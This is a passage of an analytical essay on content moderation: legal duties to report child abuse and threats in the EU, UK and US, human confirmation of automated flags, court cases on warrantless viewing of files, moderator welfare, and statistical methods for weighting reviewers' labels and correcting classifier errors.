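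Conversations are usually harder still. Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, may involve weeks of ordinary-looking messages, and a reviewer may not know how old either person is. Threats are difficult because even when the words are clear, the reviewer has to judge whether the writer means them.

The less certain cases are often more urgent, because a new image may come from abuse that is happening now. A known image may have circulated for years, though each new copy still harms the person in it. Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* describes a user who uploaded several indecent images and videos of children. Some looked like first-generation material, meaning it had not been seen online before, so the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) quickly passed the case to a local police force. The police protected a child and arrested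 the user, who was later sentenced to nine years in prison.

### When a company has to report

Article 18 of the DSA requires a company that hosts users' content to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The duty has covered hosting companies of every size since February 2024.

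Article 18 doesn't list the crimes it covers, though a recital mentions human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism. Germany's federal police, the BKA, say the company must first assess, from the content of each case, whether there is a threat to life or safety. Whether it must report a case can also depend on national law. Announcing a suicide isn't a crime in Germany, so companies don't have to report it there, but the BKA accepts such reports.

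Article 18 doesn't explicitly require a person to make this assessment, and leaves open whether a classifier's score is enough to make a company "aware" of a crime. If it were, a company might have to report thousands of false alarms. Someone also has to explain the suspicion, since companies should provide the content, the time of publication, an explanation and the information needed to identify the user. Last winter, the European Commission asked companies and others which parts of the duty needed clarification and which crimes national laws bring under the article (*Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions*, 2026).

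The UK duty is narrower. Since 7 April 2026, services on which users share content have had to report the child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect, unless someone has already reported it to an equivalent foreign body. Companies based outside the UK have to report only content linked to the UK. The duty will apply to search engines later. Ofcom notes in its *Annual report on notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* that the Online Safety Act doesn't oblige companies to report other illegal content to the police.

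The UK duty covers known and new images as well as grooming, whether a user, a hash match or other software led the company to the content. It doesn't require companies to look for it. However, under Ofcom's decisions of 16 November, some services would have to look for new abuse images, and every correct detection could then lead to a report. Ofcom also wants companies to ban users who share child abuse content, so someone wrongly flagged could lose their account as well as come to the attention of the police.

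A company that fails to report can face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Reporting false information can be a crime under the Act, but only if the person knows it is false or is reckless about whether it is. A company that honestly mistakes a family photograph for abuse probably faces little legal risk. Companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to avoid missing a case than to avoid reporting an innocent person, and the Act doesn't require a person to confirm a case before the company reports it.

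US law has a similar imbalance. Companies must report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline reporting system and passes reports to police around the world. The duty begins when a company has actual knowledge of the apparent crime. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and raised the maximum fine to $850,000 for a large company's first knowing failure to report. US law doesn't require companies to search for abuse or to have a person look at a file before reporting it.

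Many reports from American companies reach other countries through NCMEC. Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026) tells companies that already report everything to the CyberTipline not to send the same reports to the NCA. The BKA likewise accepts the NCMEC report number in place of a second full report. This avoids duplicates, but also means the quality of American companies' reviews affects police work in Britain and Germany.

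### The EU's rule on prior human confirmation

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so messaging and webmail companies need an exception to scan them for abuse. The current exception is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). It lets companies scan voluntarily, but they must not report previously unidentified abuse material or the solicitation of children "without prior human confirmation".

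The rule doesn't cover matches with known material. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* describes the rule too broadly when it says a human must verify suspected cases before companies forward them to the authorities. For known images, the regulation requires only human oversight in general and human intervention "where necessary". A company could therefore report a hash match automatically if its system is reliable enough. The rule doesn't apply to public posts, voice messages or end-to-end encrypted chats either, because they fall outside the regulation.

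The distinction between known and new images is sensible, but it makes the reviewer's decision on a new image more important. Once a company has reliably identified an image as abuse material, it may turn the image into a hash. Later matches count as known, so nobody has to confirm them. If the reviewer was wrong, one mistake could lead to reports about everyone who shares the harmless image. A second person should probably check an image before its hash enters a database, especially if other companies use the same database.

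For grooming, the regulation limits software to looking for patterns and risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. The software must not be able to work out the substance of the messages. A person who confirms a case will normally have to read them, so the safeguard against false reports also intrudes on privacy. The regulation doesn't define "confirmation" or specify how much training or time the reviewer should have. A moderator who clicks "yes" after two seconds might formally satisfy the rule, although a report to the police seems serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to require a real assessment.

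Companies will also have to report how often each technology produces false positives and what they do to limit errors. The first reports, due in early 2027, could show whether human confirmation is working if companies report the software's errors before review separately from those that remain after it.

The exception's predecessor was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed extending it by two years. The Parliament wanted a shorter extension with a narrower scope. Its version would have allowed companies to search for new material and grooming only in targeted cases, after a specific report, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Negotiations with the member states failed, and the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's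 *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The old rules then expired.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. They criticised the EU for failing to give them legal certainty. During the gap, they could no longer rely on the exception that had made such scanning lawful, and the confirmation rule attached to it had also expired.

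The member states gave final approval to the new regulation on 23 July, and it applies until 3 April 2028. The Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages. However, the article on permitted scanning still allows companies to look for new material and grooming without a specific report, which the Parliament had wanted to limit.

The two institutions are still negotiating a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026), they have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from this law as well. At least nine member states want companies to be able to search for known and new images and for grooming. As Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the Parliament insists on targeted searches with a judge's permission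 and wants to limit them to known material.

*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that important points remained unresolved in negotiations due to finish on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation continues. If the Parliament's position prevails, prior human confirmation will matter much less for scanned messages, because companies won't be allowed to search for most of the content that now requires it.

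### Why US courts ask who opened the file

In the US, whether an employee looked at a file can also affect whether the police may open it. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches but doesn't apply to searches that private companies carry out on their own initiative. If a company has already searched something, the police can generally repeat that search without a warrant, but not go beyond it.

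Suppose software matches an email attachment to a known abuse image, and nobody at the company opens the attachment. If a police officer then opens it, is the officer repeating the company's search or going further?

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC without opening it, and an analyst there looked at all four images. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was acting as part of the government or on its behalf, and that its search had gone further than AOL's. This was a fairly easy case because AOL had learned nothing about the other three images. Courts later let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

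*United States v. Miller* (2020) was a harder case because the detective opened only two email attachments that Google's software had matched, by hash, to images Google employees had seen before. The Sixth Circuit held that the detective didn't need a warrant to open them because the match made it virtually certain what they would show. Miller had not challenged the reliability of the hash matching.

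The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had matched four attachments and sent them to NCMEC with a general label for the kind of abuse they showed. A police investigator opened them and described them in detail in a search warrant application. The court held that he had learned much more from the images than Google had told him, and it threw out Wilson's federal conviction. A California state court had upheld a search of the same images in a separate prosecution of Wilson.

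In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that police needed a warrant to open a matched file that no Google employee had opened. It still upheld the conviction because the officers had reasonably believed the search was lawful.

The courts' disagreement is only partly about accuracy. Miller seems right that a reliable match leaves very little doubt about what a file contains. But Wilson also has a good point, because a person who is almost certain that a picture shows abuse still learns something by looking at it. The investigator had to open the files to get details for his warrant application that the match didn't provide.

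The reasoning in Miller would also be hard to apply to a classifier. When a hash matches, an employee has normally seen a copy of the image before. When a classifier flags a new image, nobody at the company has seen any version of it, and a score of 0.97 gives the police much less information than a match does.

Companies can avoid the dispute by having an employee open each file and recording this in the CyberTipline report. In the EU, human confirmation mainly protects the user from a mistaken report. In the US, it can do this too, but it also makes it easier for the police to examine the file without a warrant.

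Congress can't easily solve the problem by requiring companies to search users' files, because courts might then treat the companies as government agents, and their searches could need warrants too. This helps explain why US law requires companies to report abuse but not to search for it.

### What investigators receive

Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati* puts the number of reports of online child sexual abuse at over 23 million in 2025, up from one million in 2010. The 2025 reports contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. These appear to be worldwide CyberTipline figures.

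The number of reports NCMEC receives doesn't show how many offenders or victims there are, because many people may share the same video and one person may cause several reports. The total also depends on how companies file reports. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about the same viral incident.

Reports in the categories that need human confirmation in the EU seem to be growing especially fast. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the Commission says that reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and that reports of grooming have increased twelvefold. Better detection and the wider US reporting duty may explain some of the growth, but companies still have a larger number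 of difficult cases to review.

The most detailed study of what happens to the reports is Stanford's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), for which Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues interviewed 66 people from technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. Investigators said they had far too many reports and often couldn't tell which to pursue first. Two reports might each contain one image and a username, but one might lead to someone abusing a child and the other to someone who shared a shocking picture in anger.

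Many reports lacked basic details, such as useful information about the user or the reason the company sent them. Some companies also failed to indicate whether an employee had viewed the file. NCMEC staff and police may then be unable to open it without a warrant, even if an employee did view it. Companies could fix this by filling in one field correctly. Grossman and colleagues recommended that companies put more engineers and experienced staff to work on their reports. Their interviews describe the problems in detail but can't establish how common each one is, and companies may have improved since then.

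In February 2026, the Guardian reported that American child abuse investigators were receiving large numbers of useless tips from Meta, which some investigators blamed on automated moderation. One investigator, who testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, called many of the tips "junk". Some tips described behaviour that wasn't a crime, while others lacked the image or text needed to investigate. Meta defended its record of working with law enforcement.

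It's hard to know how much of this is due to automation. The REPORT Act had also widened the reporting duty and raised the fines, which would encourage companies to report doubtful cases even if people reviewed every one. Still, the investigators' experience is good evidence that removing a doubtful case from a company's queue may only move the work to the police.

Amazon's reports show that hash matching can cause the same problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon. The company had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models. NCMEC said it could do little with the reports because they didn't include where the images came from. Amazon replied that it didn't have those details and that it deliberately set its matching tool to catch too much, which produced many false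 positives.

A loose matching threshold makes sense for filtering training data, because wrongly excluding a picture does almost no harm, but it makes much less sense for deciding what to report. Amazon could have excluded every possible match from its training data and had people confirm a smaller group before reporting it to NCMEC. Without information about their source, though, even the confirmed images might have been of little use.

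### A father's medical photographs

Human confirmation doesn't guarantee that a report is right. In *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), the New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill described the case of a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021 his young son had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics.

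Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs, and also his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. Google had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and stored files.

The photographs were new, so they couldn't have matched a database of known abuse images. Google's classifier had flagged them, and under Google's procedure a human moderator confirmed such cases before the company reported them. Mark appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google refused to restore the account. The police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google didn't change its decision even after Mark sent it the police report.

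Google told Hill that its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in the photographs, and that paediatricians advised its team. It also said it had found another video on the account, showing a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this was probably a private family moment. The reviewers may well have followed their instructions carefully, but they didn't have the conversation with the nurse, which made the purpose of the photographs obvious.

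More reviewers looking at the same pictures might therefore have made the same mistake. A better check would have considered the context, perhaps including whether the photographs were part of a series or whether anyone had shared them widely. But searching the rest of someone's account to clear them is also a serious intrusion, and in Mark's case a wider search only gave Google another reason to suspect him.

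The company also can't always ask the user for an explanation before it makes a report, because a real abuser could destroy evidence or threaten the child. It can at least have a reviewer who hadn't worked on the case decide the appeal afresh, considering the user's explanation and any medical or police records. If the report turns out to be wrong, the company should tell the organisation that received it and remove any hash it made of the photographs.

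### The account OpenAI did not report

In another case, reviewers noticed the danger but decided not to call the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated system had flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI said the account hadn't met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company contacted the police after the attack.

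The classifier had flagged the conversations, and the employees who reviewed them took them seriously. They had confirmed the violation and banned the account, so a rule requiring human confirmation would have changed nothing. They had to decide separately whether the user's words justified calling the police.

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its standard. A user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time for the company to consider the danger imminent. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also said it would consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It had also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, and promised to get better at detecting people who return.

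The change seems justified, because people who plan an attack may never tell a chatbot when and where it will happen. But the important account is easier to recognise after an attack than before one. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts with disturbing violent content, and two of the users are planning to hurt someone. A strict standard might produce 20 reports and catch one of the two, while a looser one might catch both but produce 300 reports. Under the looser standard, the police would have to investigate 298 people who weren't planning an attack, some of them novelists or people in a mental health crisis who might react badly to an armed officer at the door.

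Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later. The police already knew the attacker from earlier calls about mental health. A report might have added an important warning, or officers might have found no grounds to act.

Reporting only imminent threats also fits poorly with Article 18 of the DSA. Where that article applies, a company must report a suspicion that a life-threatening crime is "likely to take place", even if it doesn't expect the crime to happen soon. Reviewers therefore need a referral standard that reflects local law, and someone senior who can decide quickly when they disagree. Recording the reasons for not reporting a case would also help the company reconsider it if the user returns.

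### What confirmation costs the reviewers

Whenever a rule requires a person to confirm abuse, someone has to look at it. In the invented example with a billion pictures, reviewers would have to examine about 109,000 flagged images. At 30 seconds each, this would take some 900 hours, which isn't much for a large company, but the reviewers would see the sexual abuse of a child in 9,000 of those images.

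In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for a contractor. The diagnoses were evidence in the moderators' lawsuit against Meta and the contractor, and the people who joined it probably weren't typical of all moderators.

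Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024). Just over a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content more often tended to have more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Supportive colleagues seemed to help. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't prove that the content caused the distress, but the pattern is consistent with that.

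Companies can blur images, show them in grey or mute the sound, and let the reviewer reveal only what is necessary. They can also limit the time people spend on this material and provide proper psychological care. Removing duplicates before review is even better because it spares reviewers from seeing the same abuse image hundreds of times. But these measures can reduce accuracy. A reviewer who sees a blurred, grey picture may miss the redness that shows why a parent photographed a child for a doctor.

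The EU's confirmation rule exempts known images, which spares reviewers many pictures that people have already examined. The decisions in Wilson and Maher give American companies a reason to have an employee open the file, because the police can then start work sooner. When a file reliably matches a known image, the employee's review adds very little certainty about what it shows. It would be kinder to leave the file closed and have the police get a warrant, as long as judges can issue one quickly when a child may be in danger.

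## How moderators' decisions are weighted and fed back

When a reviewer confirms a new abuse image and the company hashes it, that decision applies to every later match. Platforms also train classifiers on more routine decisions, test new software against them and use them to judge which reviewers to trust.

### From one decision to a changed system

Suppose software removes a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, and a moderator puts it back. The platform stores the post with a label, which is the moderator's answer, "acceptable under the hate speech rule". The platform should also record which version of the rule applied and whether the moderator had seen the software's decision, because both affect how useful the label is later. If several people have judged the post, the platform combines their answers.

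Engineers then look for the cause of the mistake. They can delete a bad hash or move a threshold, as they might after a random check. If a classifier treats the slur itself as a violation, they need to retrain it on many posts in which people quote slurs. If a language model applies a written rule, someone can add a sentence about quotation to the rule. Before release, engineers should test the old and new versions on the same labelled posts. Nobody should have used these posts to make the change, since a model may have memorised the ones it trained on.

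Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at TikTok, describe the company's feedback loop in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day and uses the labels to measure how common problems are and to train the smaller models that act on users' videos. For clear rules, one person used to label each video. For subjective rules, two people did, and a third decided if they disagreed.

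A large AI model now replaces one labeller. If the rule is clear and the model is confident, the company accepts the model's label. Otherwise a person also labels the video, and if the two labels differ, another person decides. Quality staff check a random sample of the accepted labels, and the company feeds labels it corrects after an appeal back into training.

This reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions, with overall quality required to be at least as good as with people alone. That standard was fairly low for sexually suggestive videos, where the human labels had an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1).

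### Retraining a model or rewriting the rule

Retraining a model can take many labels. Chen and colleagues trained their first labelling models on one to five million videos per rule. TikTok often updates its labelling guidelines monthly, and it must retrain its annotators each time before they can produce new labels. Some old labels will also be wrong under the new guidelines.

With a language model, the platform can put the rule directly into the model's instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) says this is appealing because someone can change how moderation works by editing a sentence. It also argues that the approach needs thorough evaluation and isn't stable enough on its own, partly because users can hide instructions to the model in their posts.

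Editing a sentence in a rule can also affect posts the rule's writer never thought about. For example, a new exception for quotations might let through insults that people put in quotation marks. One way to catch this is to add every failure to a permanent set of test posts and rerun the whole set after each edit. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that helps rule writers find or generate comments similar to one the model got wrong and see how the model handles them.

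Better policy text seems to bring modest gains. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), software expanded short policy descriptions with material from the web. The average F1 score rose from 0.752 to 0.792 with one small language model and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another. The largest gains were in subjective categories such as harassment and self-harm.

Longer instructions may not help when a decision depends on understanding a community. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. At least five community members had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general-purpose models were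 older ones such as GPT-4o, so newer models might respond better.

Examples may improve a model's accuracy more than longer definitions do. When Chen and colleagues gave their model access to labelled examples, its accuracy on sexually suggestive videos rose from 71.3% to 78.1%. Then giving it access to expanded guidelines when it was uncertain added only 0.2 percentage points, even though one definition had grown from 26 words to nearly 1,000.

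*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies even more heavily on examples. Developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, it compares each post with 40,000 earlier cases and retrieves the 16 most similar. Each retrieved case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes is applied. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, the company relabels the affected cases without changing the models.

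The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. A policy change gave 10,000 of them a new label. The system's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a conventionally trained model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%.

The comparison may overstate the new system's advantage. The conventional model's drop is roughly what one would expect if nobody had retrained it on the new labels, whereas the case library was updated with them. Someone also had to choose those labels, for about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases if the changes were evenly spread. The method therefore saves engineering work but still needs a lot of human judgement.

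### How much each answer should count

When several people label the same post, they often disagree. A majority vote gives each person equal weight, which wastes information if some are much more accurate than others.

Suppose half the posts break a rule, reviewers make their mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on violating and acceptable posts. The best method is then to give a reviewer with accuracy a the weight

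ln(a / (1 − a))

and choose the answer with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The weights come from odds. A reviewer with 90% accuracy is right nine times for every mistake, so their answer multiplies the odds by 9. An answer from a reviewer with 60% accuracy multiplies them by only 1.5. If five such reviewers agree, they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. So if one 90% reviewer says a post breaks a rule and five 60% reviewers say it doesn't, the odds are 9 to 7.6 that it does, a probability of about 54%. The single reviewer narrowly wins, but a sixth 60% reviewer on the other side would reverse the result. (Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is why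 the weights can be added up.)

The result changes when violations are rare. If only 10% of posts break a rule, the odds that a given post breaks it start at 1 to 9, and a "violates" decision from the 90%-accurate reviewer only makes them even.

Reviewers may also be better at recognising one kind of post than the other. For example, if a reviewer recognises 80% of violations and 97% of acceptable posts, a "violates" decision from them raises the odds of a violation by a factor of 0.80/0.03, or about 27, while an "acceptable" decision lowers the odds by a factor of only 0.97/0.20, or about 5. Their "violates" decisions should therefore carry more weight.

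Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If five reviewers learned the same wrong interpretation of a rule, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. This is why TikTok doesn't let AI models form a majority by themselves. Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first. Similarly, Lu and colleagues warn against filling a case library with near-identical cases, because one repeated labelling error could then win the vote.

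### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

A platform can measure its reviewers' accuracy with test posts that experts have already decided, but these take time to prepare and go out of date when the rules change. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, but platforms can also apply it to moderation labels.

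The method works because accurate people agree with each other more often than inaccurate people do. Suppose Ana and Ben are each right 90% of the time and Carl 60%, and half the posts break a rule. Ana and Ben agree on 82% of posts, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Each agrees with Carl on only 58%. The platform can observe these agreement rates and calculate all three accuracies from them, provided it assumes the reviewers do better than guessing.

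The data-labelling company Toloka describes the procedure as two alternating steps. One step uses the reviewers' error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. The other uses those probabilities to update the error rates.

In the example, the platform could start by treating every majority vote as correct. Ana and Ben would each match the majority on 91% of posts, and Carl on 67%. Carl's figure is too high because his own vote decides the majority whenever Ana and Ben disagree. The platform then uses these figures as the reviewers' accuracies and recalculates how likely each majority vote is to be correct. A majority that depends on Carl now has only a 67% chance of being right. With these probabilities, Carl's estimated accuracy falls to 61%, and Ana's and Ben's fall to 90%. After a few more rounds, the estimates settle at 90%, 90% and 60%.

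The full method gives each reviewer a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. The table can show, for example, that a reviewer misses many violations but rarely flags acceptable posts.

*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a Facebook system that estimated each reviewer's confusion matrix, the correct label for each item and the overall rate of violations. It could also treat a classifier's score as the opinion of an additional reviewer. Facebook requested another human review only when confidence in the combined answer was too low.

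Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure, and violating and acceptable posts are equally common. One reviewer with 90% accuracy isn't enough. If a second, equally accurate reviewer agrees, the odds are 81 to 1, or almost 99%, and the review can stop. If they disagree, the odds are even and a third person has to look. A good classifier could replace one of these reviewers, but only if the other doesn't see its score first. Otherwise the company would be counting the same evidence twice.

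Facebook's researchers reported in *CLARA* (2020) that CLARA saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting, and that its estimates of violation rates remained reliable when the quality of reviewers changed. These are the company's own figures, and they are now six years old. The researchers also noted a weakness, that people make more mistakes on difficult items. Meta's later paper, *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes*, addressed this by letting a reviewer's estimated accuracy vary with the classifier's score.

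### Weighting users' flags

A platform can also give more weight to users whose past flags were accurate, but it can't use the formula for reviewers. Reviewers judge every post they see, while users usually flag only posts they object to. The platform therefore knows what share of a user's flags moderators upheld, but not how many violations the user saw but didn't flag.

Suppose 1% of posts break a rule, and moderators uphold half of one user's flags. A flag from this user raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 1:1, so it should have a weight of ln(99), or about 4.6. The reviewer formula would give the user a weight of zero, because it would treat the upheld half as 50% accuracy.

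The formula would give infinite weight to a new user whose only flag was upheld, because their record is perfect. A simple fix is to add one imaginary upheld flag and one imaginary rejected flag to everyone's record. One upheld flag out of one then counts as two out of three, and 98 out of 98 counts as 99 out of 100.

A user's record also depends on whether moderators judge their flags correctly. If someone flags threats in a dialect the moderators don't understand, the moderators may reject most of those flags. The user's later flags then carry less weight, and the platform reviews fewer of the posts that could have revealed the moderators' mistake. Speakers of the dialect could help by rechecking a random sample of rejected flags.

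### When reviewers disagree about values

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every post has a correct label, but reviewers who understand a post equally well sometimes disagree about whether a platform should allow it.

Suppose ten people review posts that contain a reclaimed slur. Eight consider the posts hateful, while the other two, who belong to the community concerned, find them acceptable. Weighting by agreement will count the two as often wrong and reduce their weight, perhaps even on other posts that they understand better than the other reviewers do. A simple majority vote would also overrule them, but it would not record their different values as poor performance.

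Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that platforms should choose openly whose judgements count. Their model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The platform specifies a jury of 12 people by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. The software then picks annotators who match these characteristics and combines their predicted ratings.

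A model that predicts each annotator's ratings was off by an average of 0.61 points on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 with the standard model to 0.65.

Eighteen moderators, most of them from Discord, designed juries for a hypothetical platform. In the 16 usable responses, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

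The choice of labellers clearly affects decisions, but the experiment can't show whether the changed decisions were better, because people disagree about what would count as better. The jurors' responses are also only predictions, so no actual member of the group looks at the comment. Someone still has to decide who belongs on the jury.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the decision to real people. It cites an earlier study of a large Reddit community in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments. Usually only one moderator handles a case, so the team may never notice such disagreements.

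Venire uses a team's past decisions to predict how each moderator would decide a new case. It suggests a panel if the team is likely to be split, or if most of its members would probably disagree with the moderator handling the case. Panel members can't see their colleagues' votes until they vote themselves.

In the researchers' simulations with a large set of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending every case to one. When crowdworkers applied a real rule against rudeness from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, about 60% of cases needed a panel, which is a lot of extra work for volunteers. Six moderators later tried Venire on a practice queue, and most found it helpful for learning an unfamiliar rule, but the researchers didn't test it in a live community.

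In the simulations, a decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of all the raters. The most efficient approach was therefore to call a panel when the first moderator seemed to be in the minority. Calling one when opinion was evenly split helped much less, because the extra votes were almost equally likely to go either way.

Venire therefore doesn't protect minority views in the vote, and may cause them to be outvoted more often. But it makes the disagreement visible. Three of the eight moderators the researchers interviewed beforehand said this could lead their team to change its rules.

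### Mistakes that never become labels

A platform has no labels for posts that nobody reviewed, so retraining does little to correct a classifier's confident mistakes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, lending and content moderation. A bank, for instance, finds out whether people repay only if it lends them money.

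Suppose users invent a new insult, and the classifier assigns scores close to zero to 1,000 posts that contain it. Ten of these posts reach a reviewer because they also contain an older insult. After retraining, the classifier may detect the older insult even more reliably but still have learned almost nothing about the new one.

Appeals can create a different bias. People mostly appeal when a platform removes their posts, so successful appeals mainly show where the software was too strict. If engineers retrained it on these corrections alone, it would probably become too lenient.

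Random samples can avoid both problems, but they won't provide many examples of rare violations. In the earlier example, reviewers looked at 8,000 randomly chosen low-scoring posts and found one violation. One post is hardly enough to retrain a classifier, but if it contains the new insult, engineers can search for other posts with the same word and have people label several hundred of them. They should still keep a separate random sample for testing, because posts found by searching for a word won't represent ordinary traffic.

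Reviewers can also reinforce the model's errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 posts. Reviewers who don't know its decision recognise 900 of them as acceptable, but reviewers who do know it sometimes defer to the software (automation bias) and recognise only 600. The next version then trains on 400 wrong labels instead of 100, so it may repeat the same mistakes with more confidence. The company would also count 600 false positives instead of 900, so the classifier would seem more accurate.

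The remedy is to have people label at least some posts blind, as in a random check. Blind review takes longer if the software normally highlights the suspicious part of a post, so a platform might reserve it for random samples and training labels.

The Washington Post trained ModBot, a tool for moderating readers' comments, on moderators' past decisions. The newspaper was receiving about a million comments a month, according to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute. When ModBot's decision on a comment differed from a moderator's, engineers sent the comment to a moderator for review and then fed it back into the system. The newspaper first let ModBot screen relatively few comments and slowly increased the number.

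This was a good use of the moderators' time, because when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Ideally, the person settling the conflict shouldn't know which answer came from the software. But the method can't find comments that the moderator and the software both got wrong. If both had learned to reject a harmless dialect word, they would agree every time, and no one would review those comments again. People who know the dialect could find the mistake by labelling a random sample of the agreed cases.

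## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Suppose software gets 3% of its decisions wrong and a reviewer approves every decision without looking. The company could truthfully report that the reviewer is 97% accurate, even though the reviewer hasn't corrected any mistakes.

A better test is to plant known mistakes in the reviewers' normal queue. If the company plants 200 and reviewers catch 120, their sensitivity is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. At that rate, if 10,000 ordinary decisions included 300 mistakes, reviewers would catch about 180 and miss about 120, so reviewing every decision would cut the error rate from 3% to about 1.2%.

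That doesn't count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. If they reverse 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions, they add 97 mistakes, and the error rate is 2.2%. If they reverse more than about 1.9%, review creates more mistakes than it removes. The company therefore also needs to plant correct decisions, probably a couple of thousand.

The planted items should have clear answers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes a study by Aviv Barnoy in which a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its users judged the same real comments. The three applied different thresholds, so a moderator who reverses the software's decision may only be stricter or more lenient than the software.

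### Experiments with online posts

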